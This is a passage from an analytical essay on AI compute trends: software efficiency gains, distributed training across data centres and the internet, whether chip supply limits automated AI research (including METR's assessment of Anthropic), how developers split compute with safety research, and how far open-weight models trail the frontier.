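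Better data also complicates the estimates. Developers now filter their training text heavily and use other models to generate much of it, targeting the tasks they want a model to do well. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2 and should be about a million times more efficient if efficiency improved 10× a year. The two designs seem too similar to explain a gain that large, and Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the improvement. This would help reconcile the estimates with Gundlach's experiments, which imply only 2.23× a year but did not test improvements in data.

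Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can make software progress look especially fast because analysts usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation does save compute for a follower with access to a strong model, but a company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so the technique helps others catch up much more than it advances the frontier.

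The estimates mostly leave out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems, so they may understate progress. Ho and another researcher found that early reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10× on some benchmarks. But developers can also tune a model to do well on particular tests without making it equally good at real work, which exaggerates progress.

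Counting all these kinds of training, Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. A tenfold fall would take more than three years at the low end of that range and seven months at the high end. A legal limit on training compute would become less effective at the same uncertain rate.

A simpler comparison suggests a rate towards the lower end. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, which implies progress of 2–5× a year. This comparison covers only one pair of models and one benchmark. I put more weight on the general finding of several-fold annual progress than on any of the central estimates.

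### Training one model in many places

Software can also change where the chips have to be. In ordinary training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work through different data. After every step they exchange corrections to keep the copies identical, which requires very fast links. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days over a typical home connection, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

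DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method from Google DeepMind that lets each site work alone for longer. It has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, such as 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which gives a summary of what its copy has learned.
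4. The system averages these differences across all the sites.
5. It uses the average to update the old weights, sends the result to every site and starts again.

For M sites, the average in the fourth step is:

average difference = (1 ÷ M) × sum over all sites of (old weights − new weights)

The update in the fifth step also has momentum, meaning it carries forward part of the previous updates. This produces much better models than simply averaging the weights.

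With 500 local steps, the sites communicate 500 times less often, and quality fell only slightly in the original experiments. Communication would still take about ten years in the DeepSeek-sized run, so developers also compress the messages. They send less precise numbers, or only the largest changes, and each site saves what it left out to add to a later message. A version called Streaming DiLoCo sends one part of the model at a time while training continues.

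The loss of quality grows with the number of sites. In scaling-law experiments by Charles and colleagues (2025), which Epoch AI summarises, going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Nobody has tested anywhere near 10,000 sites, but if the pattern held, training across that many would take about six times as much compute as training an equally good model in a single data centre.

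### Google's experiments across data centres

In the original DiLoCo, every site has to wait for the slowest one before merging updates. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes this requirement. A coordinator merges the updates that are ready, waits briefly for late ones if there is time to spare, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. If a site fails, the others continue training, and the failed site catches up when it returns.

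The team tested the method on models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and on models that use only some of their weights for each token. The table gives results for the 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, with simulated failures among 1.2 million chips. The bandwidth figures are for eight data centres and come from Douillard's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026).

| Measure | Conventional training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
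|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed (gigabits per second) | 198 | 0.84 |
| Share of time spent on useful training | 58% | 88% |
| Average score on text tests | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Average score on image tests | 59.4 | 58.6 |

The method cut communication by a factor of more than 200 with almost no loss of quality. The evidence on reliability is weaker, because the team used only about a thousand chips and simulated the rest. They assumed that each chip fails once a year, so a group of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds. Douillard gives a larger gap, 88% against 27%, but the conventional system in that comparison cannot continue with fewer chips when some fail. The 58% in the table is a fairer comparison because it comes from a system that can.

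Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, more than 20 times faster than conventional training over similar distances. It used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which are common between data centres but 30 to 80 times faster than a typical home upload connection.

The method can also use chips that would otherwise sit idle. In one test, the team began with four groups of chips and sometimes had access to twelve more. For the same total computation, the extra chips cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for the conventional method. In another test, older and newer generations of Google's TPUs worked together without reducing the model's quality. If this works at larger scales, counting only the biggest sites will underestimate the hardware available for a sudden, very large training run, because scattered and ageing chips could contribute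 too.

A large company could use distributed training to get around a local shortage of electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, because these are simpler to operate. Either way, the company would still need to own or rent an enormous number of chips.

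### Training over the public internet

Smaller organisations have used related methods to pool computers owned by different people. The table lists four of the largest runs, with training compute estimated at six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
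| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | Anyone with suitable hardware |

Covenant-72B was the largest such run when its developers described it in March 2026. Participants trained separately for 30 steps, then shared only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using two bits for each value. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*).

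Anyone could join without permission, so someone could submit useless or harmful updates. A validator therefore tested whether a sample of updates improved the model. It also assigned each participant data to train on, and penalised anyone whose update helped more with other data, a sign of copying. The developers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which excludes nearly all private individuals.

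The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on almost twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests, including HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, where it scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%. The two models had different training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet. Llama 2 also dates from 2023 and is far behind the frontier models of 2026.

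Pluralis-8B is smaller but more relevant to people with ordinary hardware. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 computers, most with consumer GPUs, trained it over 40 days while participants joined and left. Each computer held only part of the model, so none needed enough memory for all of it. The system was 63% as efficient as a centralised group of H100s, and the model was nearly as good as one trained in the usual way.

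These projects still use far less compute than frontier training. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B and nearly 20,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had been growing about 20× a year, compared with 5× for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

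Epoch AI doubts that they will, because finding enough chips is harder than connecting them. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, simulated proteins on people's spare machines. At its peak it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the total used to train Grok 4. The computers that maintain Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and AI projects would need to give people a similarly strong reason to contribute.

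Some kinds of post-training suit scattered hardware better. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the most successful ones. Separate computers can generate these attempts with little communication, even if their copies of the model are a few updates old. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained this way on more than 800 groups of machines, with four times as much compute used to generate attempts as to update the model.

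Software progress could also let internet projects reach today's frontier capabilities without ever matching the frontier's compute. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, software progress would make up for a 1,000-fold gap in compute in three years. It would take ten years at 2× a year and less than two at 50×. The wait would be longer if the new methods work best in very large runs, and shorter if the projects can distil a stronger model. Barnett warns that distributed training could let someone build a dangerous model on many small groups of chips, each below the size that a government monitors.

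## Company data: whether chips limit automated AI research

Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive. If AI systems learn to do their work, a company could add tens of thousands of automated researchers at once, as in Davidson's toy calculation. The software feedback loop might then become a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without additional chips.

But researchers also need chips, because they can't tell whether a new training method works without training a model with it and measuring the result. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the sceptic's case as a short dialogue. The sceptic argues that developers could waste fewer chips by planning their experiments better, but eventually they would have no waste left to remove. After that, extra researchers would only lengthen the wait for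 chips. Progress would slow because the easiest ideas are found first and each new one takes more experiments.

If the sceptics are right, the supply of chips limits how fast AI research can go even when AI does the research, so anyone who controls that supply could slow the research. Otherwise, a company could make a great deal of progress with the hardware it already owns.

### How labour and chips combine

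Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is low for a taxi firm with ten cars, which gains little by hiring a hundredth driver, and high for a farmer who can harvest the same field with either one machine or many workers.

The standard formula, in which the elasticity stays constant, looks like this when applied to AI research:

research input = (γ × chips^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

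Here σ is the elasticity, γ is the weight on chips, and "chips" means the compute available for experiments. When σ is 1, the formula becomes chips^γ × labour^(1−γ).

Suppose chips and labour have equal weights, both start at 1, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while the chips stay the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so:

research input = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/100)⁻¹ = 1 ÷ 0.505 ≈ 2

A hundredfold increase in labour only doubles the research input. At an elasticity of 1, the input rises tenfold, the square root of 100. The table adds other elasticities and a much larger increase in labour.

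| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Limit with endless labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 3.7× | 5× | 5× |
| 0.83 | 6× | 24× | 32× |
| 1 | 10× | 1,000× | None |
| 2.58 | 35× | About 320,000× | None |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research, however many AI researchers a company runs, but the ceiling may be far away. With 100 times the labour, elasticities of 0.83 and 1 give fairly similar results, and the gap becomes enormous only much later. It would therefore be hard to tell from the early stages of automation alone whether a ceiling existed.

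### When progress would keep accelerating

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into a model of software progress:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × (research input)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. If φ is below 1, percentage gains get harder to find as the software improves. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at the same time.

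The model then supposes that someone invents an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. Better algorithms let the same inference chips run more copies of it:

labour = human researchers + (A × inference compute ÷ compute needed per copy)

Whitfill and Wu hold the number of chips and people fixed. Whether A then grows explosively, meaning that its growth rate rises without limit, depends on the elasticity.

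| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth | Example with φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, so no explosion |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.85, so no explosion |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so an explosion |

If the elasticity of substitution between chips and labour is above 1, labour can stand in for chips. Better software then provides more labour, which produces better software, and this loop speeds up if ideas do not become too hard to find. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier research by Erdil and colleagues, which found this possible but on mixed evidence. If the elasticity is below 1, the supply of chips limits the research input however much labour is added, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off explosive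 growth without AI.

A company can fail to meet these conditions and still progress dangerously fast. At an elasticity of 0.83 and equal weights, research input could rise towards 32 times its starting level before the shortage of chips stopped the growth.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from what companies bought as compute became cheaper and staff more expensive. A company that can easily swap one for the other should shift strongly towards whichever gets cheaper. In the model, if wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises about threefold at an elasticity of 0.5, tenfold at 1 and 380-fold at 2.58.

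The data covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The results use 27 company-years, although the periods listed for the four companies add up to 25. The basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour could replace chips quite easily.

A second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. It replaces research compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments that this compute could run. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

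The two versions give different results because they price the same purchases differently. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it. In the basic model, this means that they readily replaced labour with computing. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, even compared with wages. If the price of a FLOP halves while the largest run needs ten times as many, one such experiment costs five times as much. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something as its price rises probably cannot do without it.

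The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. They acknowledge that this assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second calculation, so the very close statistical fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

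The basic estimate is also less stable than it seems. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when the data are limited to 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but only values below 1 imply a ceiling on research. With equal weights, that ceiling would be around 300 times the starting level, so it would matter only late in an explosion. I think the study clearly shows what the answer depends on, but I would not use either number in a forecast.

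### Do experiments have to keep growing?

One way to choose between the two versions is to look at how much compute researchers needed for inventions that worked. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training, the main stage of training, in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to develop it and the speed of the hardware. Among the improvements that needed substantial resources, the compute required doubled every year.

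Compute for frontier training runs has grown much faster, at about 5× a year. At those two rates, the fraction of a frontier run needed for a compute-intensive invention would fall about a hundredfold in five years. This counts against the strict view that experiments must keep pace with the largest models. However, a list of inventions in two published models leaves out failures and whatever the most secretive companies have found. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the biggest gain they measured, from switching to transformers, was much smaller in small models, so a company that tested only small models might reject its best idea.

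Epoch AI has argued that chips would stop a software explosion early. As Forethought quotes the argument, nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, but inputs in other parts of the economy are often hard to replace. Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI thought an elasticity this low would make an explosion "fizzle out" before efficiency improved even tenfold. Forethought calculates, with equal weights and some rounding, that research could then never go more than about six times as fast as now.

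Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. Estimates for factories usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. These estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers could also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

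Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment at a given level of capability, so researchers can run more of these experiments each year on a fixed stock of chips. A sceptic could answer that only near-frontier experiments matter and that their number stays fixed. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen a great deal in the past ten years, because the compute used in training runs grew faster than the supply of AI compute, yet software progress did not slow down.

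This reply is good evidence against a rigid limit, but it does not show that near-frontier experiments are unimportant. The companies in Whitfill and Wu's data hired many more people during those years, and the extra staff may have made up for having fewer large experiments. The reply also conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that each company could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments. Better records of which experiments companies actually ran would help both sides.

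Forethought also argues that companies would reorganise their research around abundant labour. They could stop unpromising experiments early, look for methods they can test in smaller experiments, or improve the tools around a finished model. Fast AI systems might reorganise an industry in weeks rather than the years it takes people. A bottleneck would stop progress only if it blocked all of these approaches.

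Forethought concludes that the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of chips would hardly matter at first but could matter a lot later. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will at some point rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The elasticity range depends heavily on a judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that unlimited brilliant labour would surely speed up research more than tenfold. Someone who doubts this can accept most of the other arguments and still expect chips to limit the speedup early on.

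### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By 2026, AI was doing enough research for an outside group to look for the effect directly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

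The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating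 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are still consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. Even in October 2026, AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers saw "signs of life".

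METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is the most important finding for a sceptic about chips, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include the analysis of the bottlenecks.

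Anthropic is also only one company, and its chip supply was growing quickly, so its experience is a poor test of what happens when a company can't get more chips. Leading developers can still grow for a while by taking chips from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

METR's assessment shows that a shortage of chips had not stopped AI from speeding up research at one well-funded developer. A study of several companies would be more informative about the elasticity. If a developer whose chip supply grew slowly sped up its research as much as Anthropic did, chips would look less important.

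### How much credit belongs to the chips?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. How much compute for experiments contributed is a separate question, and the answer affects estimates of how much AI alone could speed up research.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the doubling to estimate how much researchers' own speed had changed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if training compute grew no faster than before, the rate of software progress must have more than doubled. Cotra suggests it rose by a factor of roughly 2 to 3. For example, if software accounted for half of earlier progress, it would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

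Research labour is in turn only one input to software progress. Cotra assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 and equal weights for the inputs, so labour must rise by the square of the speed-up. Making progress 2 to 3 times faster would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, so the required increase today might be about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

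This calculation is sensitive to the elasticity. Suppose that software progress is proportional to research input, that progress must become 2.5 times as fast, and that chips and labour have equal weights. If experiments get no extra compute, labour must rise about 4.5 times at an elasticity of 2.58, 6 times at 1, and 11 or 12 times at 0.7. At 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough. The staff's estimate of 12 fits an elasticity of 0.7, but people are not reliable judges of their own productivity.

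Records of employees' code are a rougher check. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code was as good and concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

Experiments probably did get extra compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips when they can test more ideas. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI makes labour four times as productive and research compute also quadruples, research goes four times as fast, and compute accounts for 45% of the speedup. Dividing METR's 80% in the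 same way attributes 44 percentage points to AI and 36 to compute.

The split depends on how easily Anthropic could get the chips. It would have to buy more or divert them from training and paying customers, and both become more costly as the amounts grow. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, AI would deserve the full 80% only if each doubling of research compute made the next unit about 2.5 times as expensive. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher who told METR that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

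METR may have credited AI with the gains from the extra chips, on the grounds that nobody would have needed them otherwise. That is reasonable as an account of what happened. Separating the effect of AI from the effect of the chips matters more to a government considering a limit on research compute, because the acceleration would have been much smaller if the supply of chips had stayed fixed. In Tadepalli's model, making labour four times as productive speeds up research by a factor of only 2.1 without more compute.

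### How developers divide their chips

A large developer uses its chips mainly for experiments, final training runs, serving customers and safety research. Companies rarely publish how much goes to each. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites the 2026 accounts of one leading developer, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

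Anthropic provides the most specific figures on safety research. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI used about 12%. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute does not directly measure effort. For example, a team that reads a model's answers or looks for ways to trick it may need many people but few chips.

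A single week is also a small sample, and a large training run that week would have made the share for safety look lower than usual. Bot Mutiny reports that METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but that Anthropic dropped that part of the work before METR reached a conclusion.

Anthropic published the figures along with a measure of how much of its research AI does. IT之家 reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and had Claude, its own AI model, judge how far each kind was automated. By August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude could have overestimated or underestimated its own contribution, but if the rise is even roughly right, demand for experiments is likely to grow quickly. Safety researchers would then have to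 compete for chips with a growing number of AI systems doing research.

### Would more chips help safety research?

Gan's paper models this competition with a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers while AI advances from automating software work to outperforming the best human experts. In the baseline, capability research gets 50%, safety 5% and customers 45%, and the transition takes 18 months. Safety therefore gets about 9% of the research compute, a larger share than Anthropic reported.

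The pace of capability research depends on the compute it uses:

pace = research productivity of the current model × (capability research's share × total compute)^0.5

With an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling compute doubles the pace. Total compute doubles every six months in the baseline, and stronger models do research faster.

According to the equation, if the developer had twice as many chips throughout and divided them in the same proportions, capability research would go about 41% faster at any given date and level of capability. The 18-month transition would take about 14.4 months. Safety researchers would also have twice as many chips, but they would learn no faster, because Gan assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute and not on the amount. They would have about three and a half months less to learn. A shorter transition would, however, leave less time for the part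 of the danger that builds up while a risky model is in use.

This result depends largely on the assumption about safety learning, which seems too strict. The assumption makes sense for work that has to keep up with the models under study, since testing a larger frontier model takes more compute. But a team with twice the chips can finish a fixed task, such as checking ten million answers from one model for signs of deception, in half the time, so the assumption fits such tasks less well. Safety research probably gains something from cheaper hardware, but so does capability research, which starts with about ten times as much hardware.

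The developer could divide the extra chips differently. If it doubled its stock but kept the same number of chips on capability research, that work would use 25% of the larger total and the transition would still take 18 months. Customers could keep their 45% share, which would double their computing power, and safety research could have the remaining 30%. More hardware can therefore support a great deal of safety research without slowing the transition, but the developer has to give up the faster transition that the same chips could make possible.

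A developer with no extra chips could also double its safety share by moving five percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety, which would lengthen Gan's 18-month transition by less than three weeks. The delay is short because capability research responds weakly to compute in this model. It would be longer if experiments were a tighter bottleneck than the exponent of 0.5 implies.

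Gan mainly asks whether customers or capability researchers should give up the chips. In one set of calculations, customers lose services worth about two months of the average level during the transition, and the developer uses most of the compute early, when new safety knowledge can protect everything that follows. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting risk. The starting risks are assumptions taken from a scenario, so the results only illustrate how the model works.

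Whether chips should come from customers or capability research depends partly on whether research hardware can later serve customers. If it can, customers lose a lot when the transition ends later, and Gan finds that the compute should come from their share. If it cannot, some should come from capability research. Anthropic has described its compute as "a single, fungible pool", but warns in the same filing that some of its infrastructure may prove poorly suited to its needs. Under the accounts that put 73% of spending on things other than serving paying customers, capability research has so much compute that a small cut hardly delays it, so it is the better source in either case.

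In 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to make superintelligent AI safe, over four years. The promise didn't cover compute acquired later, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as it added chips. Bengio and colleagues later called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. An inspector checking such a promise could count chips, but would also need to know what each computing job was for. Some jobs would be hard to classify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can count as safety research and also make the model more useful for automated AI research.

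## Released models and chip ownership: who can use powerful AI

People outside the leading companies can get access to a powerful AI system by training one, running a copy of someone else's model on their own hardware, or paying a company to run it for them. These options need very different numbers of chips and leave different people in control, so cheaper hardware widens some kinds of access much more than others.

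### Training, running and renting

The number of chips a training run needs depends on the total compute and how long the developer is willing to wait. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of useful work, as in the earlier examples, does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. The table divides three of Epoch AI's training compute estimates by that figure. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

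| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 145,000 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | About 19,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, open-weight) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | About 1,700 |

Running one copy takes far fewer chips, because it only has to write a few tokens per second. The main requirement is enough memory to hold the weights. Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At about half a byte each, they take up roughly 1,500 GB. That would fit on six of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, so a small company could run a model of this size. The same weights would fill 48 gaming cards, which means the largest open-weight models are still impractical to run at home.

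People who use a model through its developer's service don't need to own AI chips. OpenAI serves around a billion people this way, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The developer can monitor requests, refuse some, ban a user or withdraw the model. Customers can also rent chips from a cloud company and run an open-weight model on them. The model's developer then cannot control how they use it, though the cloud company can still close their account.

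### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day of that period, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

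The test for catching up was lenient. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older leading model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months.

Even the index's estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares results on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. Developers of closed models also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, which the index can't include.

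Newer measurements cover specific skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking tasks in the summer of 2026 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*), and Epoch AI reported that autumn on hacking and on reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (*Open-weight models*).

| What the researchers measured | Period or date | Lag of open-weight models |
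|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Summer 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The table shows no clear trend, since the general lag grew slightly while AISI's figure for the hacking lag shrank. Six or seven months is a better working figure than four for judging risk, because it comes from more recent tests of a dangerous skill.

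### What fits on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one high-end gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500. To decide which models would fit, the researchers added up the memory that a compressed model needs, using 0.54 bytes per parameter. For a model with 40 billion parameters, in gibibytes (GiB, about 7% larger than gigabytes), the sum is:

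20.1 for weights + 6.6 for the record of the conversation + 2 for other software = 28.7 GiB

The gaming card has 29.8 GiB of memory, so it can hold models of up to about 40 billion parameters. The researchers fitted one trend line to the scores of the best models that such a card could hold and another to the scores of the best models of any size, then measured the average time between the lines. The models that fit on the card lagged by 6.3 to 7.4 months on three measures of knowledge and reasoning, and by 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

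These figures assume conversations of about 8,000 tokens. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens per answer, which would increase the record to 15 GiB and leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. AI agents need even more memory.

Scores from 2026 suggest that the lag is still about a year. In February 2026 a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That was between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released a year earlier, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released ten months earlier. The comparison is rough because the score is for the version Alibaba hosts, and compressing a model to fit on a gaming card can make it worse.

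Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier AI capability will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. This conclusion is reasonable for question answering, but the evidence is much weaker for long tasks, which need more memory than a gaming graphics card has.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

For people who rent, the price of an answer matters more than the size of the model. Across six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell by between 9× and 900× a year. At those rates, work that costs $1,000 today would cost between about $1 and $110 a year from now. Matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions became 40× cheaper each year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so they may not last.

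*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a narrower range, with the price of a given level of performance falling 5× to 10× a year for frontier models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It attributes the fall to better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces such as competition. But many of the best new results came from more expensive models, so the price of the best available performance did not fall in the same way.

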